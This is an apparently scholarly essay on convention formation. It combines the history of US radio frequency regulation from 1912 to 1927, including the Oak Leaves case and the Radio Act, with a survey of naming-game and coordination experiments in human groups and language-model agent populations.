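The crossing rule is also fairly consistent with Fon and Parisi's argument that people who change roles agree on even-handed rules, since it favours no shipowner or country. The rules between different types of vessel are less symmetrical. A steamer had to keep clear of a sailing ship unless the sailing ship was overtaking it, but the drafters could justify this on the grounds that a steamer could stop and reverse.

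Governments also designed the crossing rule, which has lasted since 1863, so being designed cannot be the whole reason the larboard helm rule failed. The crossing rule made one ship responsible for keeping clear and let the other hold her course. Trinity House gave both ships the same order and presented it as following from what seamen already did. If it had openly offered the rule as an experiment, the courts would have had less reason to treat it as evidence of good seamanship, and captains would have had less reason to obey it when they could see that it was dangerous.

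## Radio frequencies in the United States, 1912 to 1927

Economists who study American radio complain that Congress abolished a sound custom under which the first station to use a frequency could keep it. Trinity House, by contrast, may have credited steamer captains with a custom they never had.

A receiver separates stations by frequency, the number of waves a transmitter sends each second. A station carrying speech or music takes up a band about 10 kilocycles (10,000 waves per second) wide. If the bands of two stations overlap, a listener within reach of both hears both programmes at once or a loud whistle.

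Frequencies were scarce almost from the start. Stephen Davis (1927), the Commerce Department's solicitor, calculated in *The Law of Radio Communication* that the broadcasting band had room for 95 channels. Canada used six of them, and the number of American broadcasting stations had stayed above 500 since 1923.

### Hoover's allocations

Congress wrote the Radio Act of 1912 with ships and telegraphs in mind. Most operators needed a federal licence, which stated the wavelengths and hours they could use. (A longer wavelength means a lower frequency.) When broadcasting took off in the early 1920s, Herbert Hoover, the Secretary of Commerce, had to accommodate it under this Act. His department first put broadcasters on one wavelength, 360 metres, and ordered amateurs off it. He later spread the stations across more wavelengths, and each year from 1922 to 1925 he held a national conference where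 broadcasters, manufacturers and engineers discussed the arrangements. The Chicago Tribune (1928), which owned a station, called the system makeshift but thought it had worked well enough.

Two lawsuits destroyed Commerce Secretary Herbert Hoover's system for allocating radio frequencies. In the first, *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co.* (1923), a New York company challenged his refusal to renew its licence. Hoover said he could find no wavelength on which the company would not interfere with other stations. A federal appeals court held that he could choose a wavelength that kept interference low but had to license every qualified applicant, so he could no longer limit the number of stations.

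The other case concerned WJAZ, a Chicago station run by the Zenith Radio Corporation. Its licence allowed it to broadcast for two hours a week, on Thursday nights, and only when General Electric's Denver station was not using the wavelength. In December 1925 Zenith broadcast outside these terms. *The Courts Aid in the Radio Tangle* (Radio Broadcast, 1927) also named WJAZ as the first station to break a gentleman's agreement that left certain wavelengths to Canada.

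The government prosecuted Zenith and lost. In *United States v. Zenith* (1926) the court held that the Act gave Hoover no power to make regulations of his own. The Act also gave him no rule for choosing between two stations that wanted the same hours, and the court would not punish Zenith under such an unclear law. In July the Attorney General advised that Hoover had no authority to assign wavelengths.

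### Seven months without control

From July 1926 until February 1927, a station could broadcast on any wavelength. Congress then created the Federal Radio Commission to license stations, and one of its members, Orestes Caldwell, described these months in the commission's first annual report (Federal Radio Commission, 1927). About 250 new stations went on the air, and some older ones raised their power five- or tenfold. Stations in the same city needed to be 50 kilocycles apart, but the gaps shrank to 20 or 10 kilocycles and sometimes to 2. Caldwell wrote that a listener might think he had bought "a peanut roaster with assorted whistles".

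The commission had to fit 732 stations into 89 channels, about eight to a channel. It found 41 American stations on or overlapping Canada's channels. Another count showed 129 stations broadcasting between the regular channels, where each disturbed the channels on both sides as well as its own. The commission thought that any plan to end interference would have to remove at least 400 stations.

It had some reason to describe conditions as bad, because it owed its existence to the confusion. Radio Broadcast also blamed the confusion for poor Christmas sales in 1926. But Davis put that year's sales of radio equipment at more than $400 million, compared with at most $1 million in 1921, so listeners had not given up on radio.

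The figure of 129 also means that about 600 stations, more than four-fifths of the total, were on the official 10-kilocycle scale although nobody could force them to be. A station gained little by leaving the scale, since it spoiled its own reception too, so the spacing survived largely as a convention. Stations had much more reason to fight over who occupied which channel.

### Why the first user might keep a frequency

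Suppose an established station and a newcomer in the same city both want one good frequency, and several poorer ones are free. The first number in each pair is the established station's payoff.

| | Newcomer stays | Newcomer moves |
|---|---|---|
| **Established station stays** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Established station moves** | 1, 3 | 1, 1 |

If neither station knows what the other will do, there is an equilibrium in which each stays with probability 2/3. They jam each other four times out of nine, and each has an expected payoff of 1. If both follow the rule that the newcomer moves, the established station gets 3 and the newcomer still gets 1. The rule is easy to follow because both know who arrived first. Like the tack rule at sea, it gives different roles to two parties who are otherwise equal.

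The priority rule is no longer self-enforcing when there are no free frequencies left. A newcomer who moves gets a payoff of 0, the same as if he stays and jams the other station, so he loses nothing by staying. With stations 50 kilocycles apart, about 20 could broadcast in one city at the same time. New York and Chicago together had more than 100. Stations in a small town could perhaps respect priority without enforcement, but in the largest cities somebody had to enforce it.

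### The Oak Leaves case

The best evidence that priority was becoming law comes from Chicago. The Tribune's station, WGN, had broadcast on 302.8 metres (about 990 kilocycles) since December 1925. According to Quimbee's case brief *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station, Inc.*, it had an audience of more than 500,000, mostly in Chicago, and no other Illinois station was close enough in wavelength to interfere. In September 1926, according to StudyBuddyPro's summary of the case, the Oak Leaves company's competing station, WGES, moved to the same frequency or one less than 50 kilocycles away.

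The Tribune obtained a temporary order against Oak Leaves from the Circuit Court of Cook County. Oak Leaves argued that the law was too uncertain for such an order before a full hearing, but in November Judge Francis Wilson disagreed. Davis reprints the main passages of his opinion. Wilson admitted that he had no precedent, so he looked for guidance in disputes over trade names, water rights and electrical interference. He gave weight to the money and time the Tribune had spent and to the audience it had built up. He reasoned that Oak Leaves had just arrived, so an order would hurt it less than continued interference would hurt the Tribune. He concluded that "priority of time creates a superiority in right".

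He ordered Oak Leaves not to broadcast close enough to WGN's wavelength to cause material interference within 100 miles of the Tribune's station. He indicated that their frequencies should be at least 50 kilocycles apart, but did not fix the distance.

Davis thought other courts would have followed Wilson if Congress had not acted. He compared a late station to a driver who finds every parking place taken and has to keep going until one is empty. His strongest analogy was to water rights in the American West. Under English common law, everyone who owned land along a stream had an equal right to reasonable use of its water. Western miners developed a different custom, which let the first person to divert the water and put it to use keep taking it. Courts and legislatures later adopted the miners' custom.

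But the water cases contain two rules, and Davis's analogy doesn't show why radio should follow the miners' rule rather than the one for landowners on an English stream. Under the landowners' rule, the court could have told WGN and WGES to share the frequency by broadcasting at different hours. Stations already did this under Hoover, and the Federal Radio Commission later required it of many more.

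The electrical cases were also less favourable to the first user than Davis's conclusion suggests. An Oregon court held that a power company had to avoid disturbing an existing telephone line wherever it could, but that the telephone company had to tolerate unavoidable interference. A Pennsylvania court said that when interference was unavoidable, the later company had to give way. The precedents therefore conflicted on unavoidable interference, which is the normal case when every channel is full.

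### What a single ruling can prove

Oak Leaves shows that one judge was willing to protect an established station, and that the station's owner thought a lawsuit worthwhile. Radio Broadcast welcomed the decision but noted that it came from "a court of limited jurisdiction". The New York station WHN soon sued another, WRNY, over a whistle on its programmes, so other broadcasters evidently hoped judges would agree with Wilson.

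The ruling is weak evidence of a custom. It was a temporary order from a trial court, and Oak Leaves had conceded that the Tribune came first. In the passages Davis reprints, Wilson didn't ask whether broadcasters generally gave way to earlier users or thought they had to. He took the principle from other trades. A court can create a rule of priority this way even if broadcasters had no such custom.

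The stations' behaviour after control ended is more direct evidence, and it doesn't favour the custom. The commission reported that many broadcasters took better channels "regardless of their existing occupants". Oak Leaves did so within three months.

People can break a custom and still recognise it, and many listeners did disapprove of how some stations behaved. Ira Grimshaw of the Commerce Department read 3,000 letters and telegrams that listeners sent to the commission. One of their most common demands was that the commission give no consideration to "pirates". But by a pirate they may have meant a station that had left the wavelength Hoover assigned to it, regardless of who had used the new wavelength first.

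The same ambiguity affects WGN. In December 1925 the Commerce Department was still assigning wavelengths, so the first station to use a frequency was usually the one officially assigned to it. Stations would have behaved the same way whether they respected first users or Hoover's list. A better test, which Oak Leaves did not provide, would be a station that took an empty, unassigned frequency after July 1926 and then claimed it against a later arrival.

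Broadcasters developed at least one practice without the government. Kirkpatrick (2011), in *Regulation before Regulation*, describes "silent nights", when the stations in a town agreed to stay off the air one night a week so that listeners could hear distant programmes. For a time even New York and Chicago had silent nights, with schedules covering two dozen or more stations, but the large cities gave up after some stations broke the agreements. Smaller cities, where the same few owners had to deal with one another every week, kept theirs throughout the 1920s. The situation was closer to a prisoner's dilemma than a coordination problem, because a station that broadcast while its rivals were silent had the whole local audience to itself.

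### What Congress did instead

On 8 December 1926, a few weeks after Wilson's ruling, a joint resolution limited broadcasting licences to 90 days. It also required applicants, before receiving or renewing a licence, to sign away any right to a wavelength, as against the United States, based on a previous licence or use. *Title 47* of the U.S. Code preserves the resolution's text.

The Radio Act of 1927 made this permanent on 23 February. It provided for the use of channels "but not the ownership thereof". A broadcasting licence could last up to three years and gave no right to the frequency afterwards. The holder could not transfer the licence without written consent. Applicants again had to waive any claim based on earlier use, "whether by license or otherwise". Congress told the commission to grant licences according to "public convenience, interest, or necessity", a standard that did not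 mention priority.

Under the waiver, a station gave up its claim only against the regulatory powers of the United States, so WGN could in theory still have invoked its priority against a rival station. But Davis expected that if the commission's own assignments caused two licensed stations to interfere with each other, they would have equal standing and neither could assert a right against the other.

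The commission gave practically all stations new assignments from 15 June 1927, on licences lasting 60 days. Its report lists twelve stations that asked for a different frequency at its early hearings. The commission refused eleven of them, including WJAZ, whose lawbreaking had started the trouble, and WGES, which had lost the Oak Leaves case.

The commission nevertheless treated existing stations much better than outsiders. All 732 kept a place on the air, though many had to share time. Commissioner Henry Bellows said that several hundred people who wanted to build new stations would have to be told they had no hope at present. Being early no longer gave a station a particular frequency, but it still helped the station stay on the air.

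New York City tested how much protection prior use of a frequency still gave a broadcaster. Its station, WNYC, had broadcast full time on 570 kilocycles since 1924, under a three-month licence that officials kept renewing. In 1928 the commission ordered WNYC to share the frequency equally with another station, WMCA. The city argued that it had acquired a property right to broadcast full time, and that the commission was taking that right without due process of law.

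In *City of New York v. Federal Radio Commission* (1929), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected the claim. It held that Congress could regulate broadcasting between states as commerce, and that the commission had to deal with the whole system, of which each station was only a unit. *The Courts Strengthen Commission's Position*, in Radio Broadcast, reported that a federal judge in Chicago had stopped a company from running a station without a licence and held that this did not violate its constitutional property rights. Both courts decided that priority did not bind the government. Neither had to say that Wilson was wrong, because neither case was a dispute between two private stations.

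### Coase, Hazlett and their critics

The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959) that scarce frequencies do not in themselves require a government to choose who broadcasts. In *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* (2010), Hazlett, Porter and Smith summarise his argument that regulators limit conflicts by restricting what stations can do, but owners could also limit them by buying and selling rights.

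In a hypothetical case, two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, and each earns $10,000 a year. Either could earn $30,000 alone. If one pays the other $15,000 a year to stay silent, each ends up with $15,000 and listeners get a clear programme. The deal is worthwhile only if the buyer can keep a third station off the frequency, so the buyer needs a right that courts will enforce.

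Coase's argument for property rights in frequencies does not depend on whether broadcasters had a custom of giving priority to first users. A government could auction the frequencies initially, and owners could trade them later.

In *Oak Leaves and the Origins of the 1927 Radio Act* (1998), Thomas Hazlett argues that stations were asserting common-law property rights, that the 1926 Oak Leaves ruling had recognised one, and that Congress passed the Radio Act to pre-empt them. The ruling was known in Washington because the Congressional Record had printed it. Congress also required licence applicants to give up the kind of claim the ruling had upheld.

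The timing is consistent with Oak Leaves being a main cause, but does not prove it. The waivers covered claims based on earlier licences as well as earlier use. After Zenith, Congress had good reason to fear that any station the new regulator moved would sue, as New York City eventually did. Congress would have wanted protection against these suits even if Wilson had ruled for Oak Leaves.

Hazlett's account also suggests that court-made rights would have brought order if Congress had left them alone. But by the commission's figures, even if courts had shut down all 250 stations that appeared after July 1926 and protected every earlier one, about 480 would have remained, roughly 150 more than the commission thought the band could hold. Most of the remaining stations would have had licences from Hoover and a respectable claim to priority.

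There would also have been many lawsuits. Eight stations on a channel make 28 pairs, so 89 channels would have had about 2,500 pairs sharing a frequency, not counting conflicts between neighbouring channels. Wilson protected WGN within 100 miles, but high-powered stations could cause a whistle on programmes much farther away, in states where his order had no force. But a few clear precedents would have discouraged most newcomers from starting a dispute, and owners could have bought out weaker stations. The courts had perhaps three months to develop such rights before the Radio Act, which was too short to show whether they could have.

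Hazlett argues that the motive for licensing was the gains that broadcasters and regulators shared from it. Existing stations gained protection from new competitors, and politicians gained influence over the stations. This is a form of the capture that Zdybel expects of designed rules. The commission's first hearings give Hazlett's explanation some support. Industry representatives were united against widening the broadcasting band to make room for more stations. The commission agreed, although it cited inconvenience to listeners as its reason.

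Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, question this account of the motive and emphasise lawmakers' fear that private owners would gain too much control over a politically powerful medium. Parts of the Act fit their explanation. Congress barred commissioners from having a financial interest in radio and told the commission to refuse licences to companies that a federal court had found guilty of monopolising radio communication. Permanent ownership would have made it harder to take a frequency back from such a company.

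These motives can coexist, since a senator who feared monopoly and a station owner who feared competition could both prefer short licences to permanent ownership. Hazlett's account of the result is better supported than his account of why each member of Congress voted for the Act, because the commission did keep existing stations on the air and newcomers off it.

### The local rules

Kirkpatrick shows that local regulation was a third possibility, though both sides mostly treat the choice as one between private rights and federal licensing. In 1923 the town of Atchison, Kansas, made it unlawful to disturb the atmosphere electrically without need. Hundreds of places passed ordinances against interference, mostly from badly shielded electrical equipment. Chicago set up its own radio commission in 1924.

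Minneapolis went furthest, just before the Radio Act. It ordered broadcasters to move their towers outside the city, with more powerful stations required to move farther away, and forbade local stations to broadcast at the same time. The city could cut off electricity to a station that disobeyed.

In 1925 Hoover proposed that the federal government set broad policy and divide up the frequencies, while regional boards decided who received the licences for their area. Commercial broadcasters, who dominated that year's conference, objected that this would bring radio under political control. The chairman of General Electric told Hoover that "there is no such thing as a region in broadcasting".

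Kirkpatrick concludes that Congress wanted to contain legal confusion as much as confusion on the air. After 1927 the new commission studied local radio ordinances and began a legal campaign against them. Local rules had limits, since a Minneapolis ordinance could not stop a powerful Chicago station from interfering at night. But they dealt with much of what annoyed listeners, including interference from faulty power lines, which priority rights would not have fixed even if the courts had fully accepted them.

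### The six questions

The Radio Act was a case of replacement, but much of the practice it replaced had begun with Hoover's assignments.

| Question | American radio, 1927 |
|---|---|
| **Was there a prior practice?** | Stations mostly kept to the official spacing, but evidence that they felt bound to respect first users is thin |
| **How many rivals did it have?** | Time-sharing, official assignment and local ordinances |
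| **Who wrote the rule?** | Congress, after years of conferences in which broadcasters had a large part |
| **Did the text keep the practice?** | It kept licensing and the commission kept the 10-kilocycle spacing, but priority gave no right against the government |
| **What enforced it?** | Loss of the licence, fines of up to $5,000 and prison terms of up to five years |
| **What happened afterwards?** | Courts upheld the commission's power, and existing stations kept a place on the air |

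Congress eventually accepted part of Coase's proposal. As Hazlett recounts in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*, the commission's successor chose among applicants at hearings until 1981, when Congress allowed lotteries for some licences. Congress did not allow auctions until 1993, and it excluded radio and television stations from them. One of Hazlett's explanations for the delay is that regulators wanted to keep their influence over broadcasting.

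## Experiments on how conventions form and whether announced rules change them

The historical record cannot show what American radio stations would have done after 1926 without the Radio Act. Experimenters can start small groups from scratch many times and change one thing at a time, but they have to study very simple conventions, usually a choice among meaningless names. Their results help show whether a group can reach a single convention with nobody in charge and whether its members change their behaviour when somebody announces a rule, two questions that the archives leave open.

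### The naming game

Most of these experiments use a version of the naming game, which Luc Steels devised in the 1990s to study how a vocabulary could arise without a designer. *Detection of communities with Naming Game-based methods* describes a minimal version from 2006. Every agent starts with an empty memory, and each step goes as follows:

1. The computer picks a speaker at random, and one of the speaker's neighbours as hearer.
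2. The speaker offers a word from its memory, or invents one if it has none.
3. If the hearer does not know the word, it adds the word to its memory.
4. If the hearer does know it, both delete every other word they have stored.

The game ends when all agents have the same single word.

In the versions for people and AI models, two players drawn at random each choose a name from a shared list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain if the names match, and in some versions both lose if they don't. Each then learns what the other chose and moves on to another random partner. Players earn nothing for agreement across the whole group. The payoffs are like those of the two steamer captains who did not care which side they kept to, but players may have ten names to choose from instead of two sides.

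Two players who match on a name have a reason to repeat it, but their next partners may have just matched on a different one, so the group may not settle on a single name. Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli tested this with people in 2015. According to *Synchronising institutions and value systems*, groups could reach a common convention without any institution to guide them, and simple changes in who interacted with whom determined whether they did. The same article presents a model of opinions in which local contact alone never produced agreement. It also says that such results should not be compared too closely, because some concern words and others drawings or opinions.

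People can also build conventions without a list to choose from. *The emergence of consensus* (Baronchelli, 2018) describes an experiment in which two people in different places had to meet in the same room of a simple on-screen building. They could communicate only through a sliding trackpad that made writing impossible. They still developed a set of distinct signs and related new signs to the ones they already had.

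Newcomers may not adopt an existing convention. Mohan and Biro (2026), in *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, had pairs of people try to choose the same colour from two on a screen. The pairs settled on arbitrary rankings of the colours and used them to choose from any combination. When experienced players were then paired with beginners, the new pairs formed a convention faster but did not reproduce the experienced player's ranking. This suggests that people can pass on the skill of reaching a convention without passing on the convention itself. The result may not apply to a single newcomer in a large, settled group, because a beginner in a pair is half the population.

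### How a minority can overturn a convention

In 2018, Centola and three colleagues tested human groups in which a committed minority switched from the group's settled name to another and kept using it whatever the others did. According to Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, the convention changed when the minority made up between 21 and 25% of the group.

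A rough calculation shows how so few people can change what the rest do. Suppose each ordinary member remembers their last five partners and uses whichever of two names most of them used. If 25% of a large group is committed to the new name, about 10% of the ordinary members will by chance have met at least three committed members in their last five meetings, and they switch. The new name now has 33% of the group, so more members meet it at least three times in five and switch too. Its share rises to 40%, 49%, 61% and eventually 100%. If only 10% are committed, about 1% of the others switch and the new name stalls at 11%. In this calculation, the new name takes over once the committed share passes about 17%.

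The committed minority needed to spread a new practice would be larger if people needed more persuading. In a simulation of 1,000 people, *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking* found that a new practice did not spread within 50,000 steps if the committed minority was below 19%, and always took off quickly if it was above 25%. Between those levels, the delay before it took off depended heavily on how many of the others were willing to explore.

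If these figures apply outside the laboratory, an authority may not need to enforce a rule on everyone it covers. A port that could fine only a quarter of the captains who used it might change the habits of the rest, because they would keep meeting ships that followed the rule. This works only for coordination problems, not for agreements like the radio stations' silent nights.

### Populations of language models

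In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had large language models (LLMs) play the game. The standard set-up used 24 copies of one model. For each interaction, the software drew two copies at random and gave each the rules, a list of ten letters in random order, and a record of its own last five interactions. Each copy gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The instructions did not mention a population or say that the partner changed.

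The researchers tested three versions of Meta's Llama and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and groups of each model settled on a single letter. Three of the models did so by the fifteenth population round, a unit that grows with the size of the group, while the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 also agreed, in a similar number of population rounds.

When the list contained the whole alphabet, the groups always settled on A, because nearly every copy chose A before interacting with any other copy. Such a shared habit is easily mistaken for a convention. More surprisingly, when the list left out A, individual copies of Claude and Llama 2 showed no significant preference on their first move, yet their groups settled on some letters much more often than on others.

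Flint Ashery and colleagues traced this collective bias in Llama 3.1 using only two letters, Q and M. On its first move, a copy of the model chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. It almost always repeated its letter after a match and switched to its partner's after a mismatch, so its second choices were still balanced.

The difference appeared at the third interaction. A copy that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 85% of the time, while a copy with the mirror-image history chose Q only 45% of the time. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, 56% of third choices were M. Later partners were then slightly more likely to meet M, succeed with it and keep it, until the whole group used it. A developer who tested one copy at a time on its first move would have found nothing unusual. Someone drafting rules also couldn't infer that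 M served the agents better than Q just because they all used it.

The bias also affected how large a committed minority had to be to overturn a convention. Theoretical models had put this critical mass between 10% and 40% of the group, but among the LLMs it ranged from 2% (a single agent in the Llama 3 groups of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was in place. Groups most easily gave up the letters they were biased against, and Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. That letter was an equilibrium in theory, because no agent could gain by being the only one to switch. We therefore cannot tell from the payoffs which conventions LLMs will keep.

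### Do the models just remember the experiment?

LLMs' training text probably includes papers on the naming game. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the models may therefore be reproducing published findings. They described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled any known theory, what to do after a success, and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and advised repeating a successful choice. Fewer correctly predicted the global outcome.

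Barrie and Törnberg also object that the program deletes an agent's other words after a match, so it is unsurprising that the agent uses the remaining word again. They doubt that disguising the game would help, since models would recognise its structure. They suggest inventing a game that no model could have seen. They concede that studies of people have a similar problem, since one found that economics students were more likely than others to reach the equilibrium in coordination games.

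Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that deleting words is a standard part of the game, and that sticking to the last successful word can slow a group down because different pairs succeed with different words. They asked the models whether the game involved one other player or a population, and every answer was one player. A model that was recalling the naming-game literature should have answered a population. If each copy had kept its first successful word, as the models advised, the group would have stayed divided.

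The experimenters' strongest evidence is that committed minorities succeeded in changing the letter the other copies of the model used. A model reciting the textbook would have kept to the established letter, as the textbook advises. These copies switched when their partners did, which is the practical test of whether a behavior is a convention or just a shared habit.

Both sides can be partly right. The models may well have learned in training to repeat what works and copy their partner after a failure. But they could not have learned from a textbook to settle on M, and different models favoured different letters. Recall could explain the rule each agent applies, while the group's choice still depended on which agents met each other. If so, data leakage matters more for someone using LLMs to study people than for someone predicting what LLMs will do, because deployed models are trained on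 the same texts.

Bin Tareaf's benchmark shows how easily an experiment's setup can produce misleading results. He ran the game with 24 copies of each of twelve smaller models that anyone can download, and recorded a convention once 95% of the last 50 interactions matched. Ten of the twelve models formed conventions. Six did so in 50 interactions, the earliest his rule could detect one. In the five of these with full records, all of the first 20 interactions matched, always on the first name in the list.

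The setup may have produced this apparent agreement without negotiation, because every copy had seen the ten names in the same order and the program had counted any unreadable reply as the first name. When Bin Tareaf gave each copy its own shuffled list, the same five models took 75 to 129 interactions, so some negotiation occurred. They still ended on the same name as before, which suggests they shared a preference for it. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, now converged in only two runs out of three and took 14 to 24 times as long as before. Every population that converged still did so 2 to 28 times faster than the classical naming game, which needed a median of 2,076 interactions.

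Small changes to the prompt could also prevent or produce a convention. Writing each agent's description as a table instead of a sentence cut the success rate of Microsoft's Phi-3 from 90% to zero. Telling copies of Llama 3.1 that they were self-interested took them from never forming a convention to always forming one.

In another variant, Bin Tareaf rewarded agents for choosing different names. He considers convention formation robust partly because this change did not reverse it. If that means the agents kept matching when it lost them points, the result is evidence against calling the pattern a convention, because they no longer had their reason to match.

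In one run of the benchmark, six committed agents among 24 overturned a convention in 162 interactions. Bin Tareaf presents this as an illustration because it is a single run of one model. He could estimate a critical mass for seven of the twelve models, and none fell within the human range. Two tipped when 20% of the agents were committed, and five needed 30% or more. In two of the remaining models, even 40% was not enough. A safe limit of one quarter for hostile agents would therefore be too high for two of the seven models and lower than necessary for the other five.

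### Memory and who meets whom

In the experiments described so far, any agent could meet any other. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, instead placed 16 copies of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in eight fixed networks where each copy had three neighbours. In four decentralised networks, short paths connected all the agents. The other four, which the researchers call centralised, had tighter local clusters and longer paths. The researchers also varied how many past interactions each agent remembered, and ran the game 432 times.

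Memory had opposite effects in the two kinds of network, as the average number of interactions before a group settled shows.

| | Remembers 2 interactions | Remembers 10 interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Decentralised networks** | 419 | 615 |
| **Centralised networks** | 926 | 190 |

In the last cell, agents settled quickly, but each cluster settled on its own letter and the differences lasted, much as separate rules persisted on the Mersey and the Thames. Agents on the bridges between clusters had the lowest success rates because they kept meeting neighbours with incompatible habits, and a longer memory made this worse.

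Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also found that the agents' choices best fitted a rule called fictitious play, in which a player assumes that partners will behave as they recently have and picks the best reply. If a fraction *b* of recent partners chose a letter, the expected payoff from choosing it is 100*b* − 50(1 − *b*). A rule under which agents repeat whatever earned them the most fitted less well. The agents therefore behaved as if they were acting on expectations about others. Lewis's definition requires such expectations, but a good statistical fit cannot establish that the agents have them in his sense.

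Agents seem to need some kind of memory to form a convention. In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, Saab and Abdallah (2026) had groups of ten agents choose among ten invented labels. None of the 45 groups without a record of past partners ended in agreement. Every group with a record agreed at some point, but the agreement didn't always last. Groups of Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized model, still agreed at the end of only 6 of 18 runs.

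Saab and Abdallah then mixed four models from different families in one group and had the software pair only agents with similar preferences. Of the 126 runs with memory, 21 ended in agreement. Pairing the same participants at random raised this to 31, and spreading the same number of conversations evenly across the group raised it to 78. Groups therefore stayed divided partly because of who met whom and partly because some agents hardly met anyone. This supports the argument that rival customs last when their followers seldom mix.

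More contact did not always help. Some mixed groups stayed divided even though agents from different model families met often and each model could reach agreement among its own copies. Conventions between companies' agents may therefore be harder to form than the other experiments suggest, since almost all of those used copies of a single model. It is reassuring that when Mehdizadeh and Hilbert showed 240 of their agents' histories to two other companies' models, those models made the same choice as Gemini about 95% of the time. But this tested only one choice at a time, and the Q and M experiment shows that a small difference can grow large when agents keep responding to each other.

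### Rules that coding agents make for themselves

Choosing letters from a list differs from the disputes of merchants and broadcasters, who wanted different things. *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) studied agents with conflicting interests. Five coding agents each had to rebuild a computer program from its executable file, usually within 25 minutes, and all five needed the same machine to run anything. Before each turn, they declared bids from a budget of 1,000 credits, could send private messages, and voted on the order. They were instructed to treat bids as the main criterion but could decide the rest themselves.

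The agents added rules of their own. One decided that lower task numbers go first in a tie, reasoning that every agent could apply this rule "without coordination". Another later applied "the board's established tie-break". In a different exchange, an agent rejected order of arrival because it had "never been established as a tiebreaker in any prior round". Unlike Judge Wilson in the Oak Leaves case, this agent treated the lack of a precedent as decisive.

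Some agents kept promises that left them worse off. One gave up a better position because of an earlier deal, writing that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". This looks more like custom than anything in the naming game, because the agent described keeping a commitment as an obligation. That description is only what the agent wrote, though, and LLMs are trained on a great deal of text about keeping promises.

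Kumar and colleagues had three AI models classify the agents' behaviour in each round of negotiation. Claude Opus 5 made rules in 19% of rounds, three other recent large models in 5 to 7%, and four older or lighter ones in 2% or fewer. All eight often relied on the standard rule of giving the shortest job priority, which they presumably knew from training. Copies of the model GLM-5.3 formed coalitions in 27% of rounds and traded favours in 18% when they had memory of earlier rounds and tasks, but did neither without it.

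These rules were fragile. Alliances sometimes collapsed into bidding wars late in a run, and a few coalitions excluded agents with equally good claims. Kumar and colleagues have not established whether agents got more work done under the rules than they would have by following the bids.

### Announcing a rule

In all these experiments the rules came from the players. To find out what an announcement adds, an experimenter has to introduce one from outside. Historical evidence is a poor substitute because legislation that sets off a change in behaviour is often itself the product of changing attitudes, as Andrighetto and Vriens (2022) point out in *A research agenda for the study of social norm change*. An experimenter can choose the announcement at random, so that it doesn't depend on the players' attitudes.

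McAdams and Nadler used the game of Hawk/Dove, also called Chicken, in which each player can insist or give way. The payoffs here are illustrative.

| | B insists | B gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **A insists** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **A gives way** | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

Without guidance, there is an equilibrium in which each player insists half the time and expects 1.5. If a message says that A should insist and B should give way, and both expect the other to follow it, A gets 3 and B gets 1. B would have preferred no message but cannot gain by ignoring it, because B gets nothing if both insist.

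Players tended to follow even a message that a random device had picked. McAdams and Nadler also had another participant deliver the message, which worked better than the random device only if that participant had earned the role on merit. An announcement can therefore have an effect without a respected author, but having one helps. This may partly explain why steamer owners adopted the rules of Trinity House, an expert body, before Parliament acted.

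In *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, the same researchers tested their theory again in two experiments closer to real legal situations.

The games in these experiments have at least two stable outcomes, so the message only has to point players to one of them. The experiments cannot show that an announcement alone would work in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Enforcing a rule

Economists usually study that harder problem with a public goods game. In Bin Tareaf's version, four players each receive 20 points and choose how many to put into a common pool. Each point in the pool gives every player 0.4 points. If all four contribute everything, each ends with 32 points, but a player who keeps all 20 while the others contribute everything ends with 44. A penalty therefore has to exceed 12 points to make this unprofitable.

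In *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non-Deterrent*, Feld and Tyran (2005) tested what they call mild law, where penalties are too small to deter violations. People did not comply when the experimenters imposed mild law, but compliance was much better when the players chose it themselves. Feld and Tyran argue that a vote for the law led people to expect others to cooperate, and that people tend to obey if they expect many others to. A self-chosen rule may therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to a coordination problem for people who will cooperate if others do.

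Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner reported a related result in 1992 in *Covenants with and without a Sword*. Their players shared a resource that each was tempted to overuse. Discussing the problem and agreeing on a plan helped even without penalties. Penalties without discussion helped much less, after subtracting what players spent on punishing one another. Groups that talked and chose their own penalties did best.

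These results support letting users adopt their own codes, as the grain dealers did with their trade rules. But groups that vote for a rule may include more cooperative people to begin with. The London insurance code is also a reason for caution, because traders soon departed from what City merchants had agreed. In the laboratory, the few players who vote on a rule are the same people it binds, whereas most London merchants had no part in drafting the code.

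Software agents may respond to enforcement differently from people. Bin Tareaf let his players spend one point to take three from another player. Such punishment raised contributions in a well-known human experiment, but it significantly lowered final contributions in four of the nine models for which he could compare play with and without it, by as much as 53% of what players had received. Contributions generally fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishment. Two models never punished anybody, and their contributions did not change.

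One reason may be that many of the models already contributed most of their points without punishment, so penalties could hardly raise contributions and could easily fall on agents that were cooperating. The models were also small, and larger ones might punish more sensibly. For now, anyone who plans to let agents fine one another should test the fines first.

### Testing a written convention on newcomers

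An experiment that fully imitated codification would let agents form a convention, write it down, and then test whether the text binds agents that had no part in it. Kumar and colleagues leave newcomers, mixed groups of models and punishment of defectors to future work. Flint Ashery and colleagues likewise list mixed populations as a next step.

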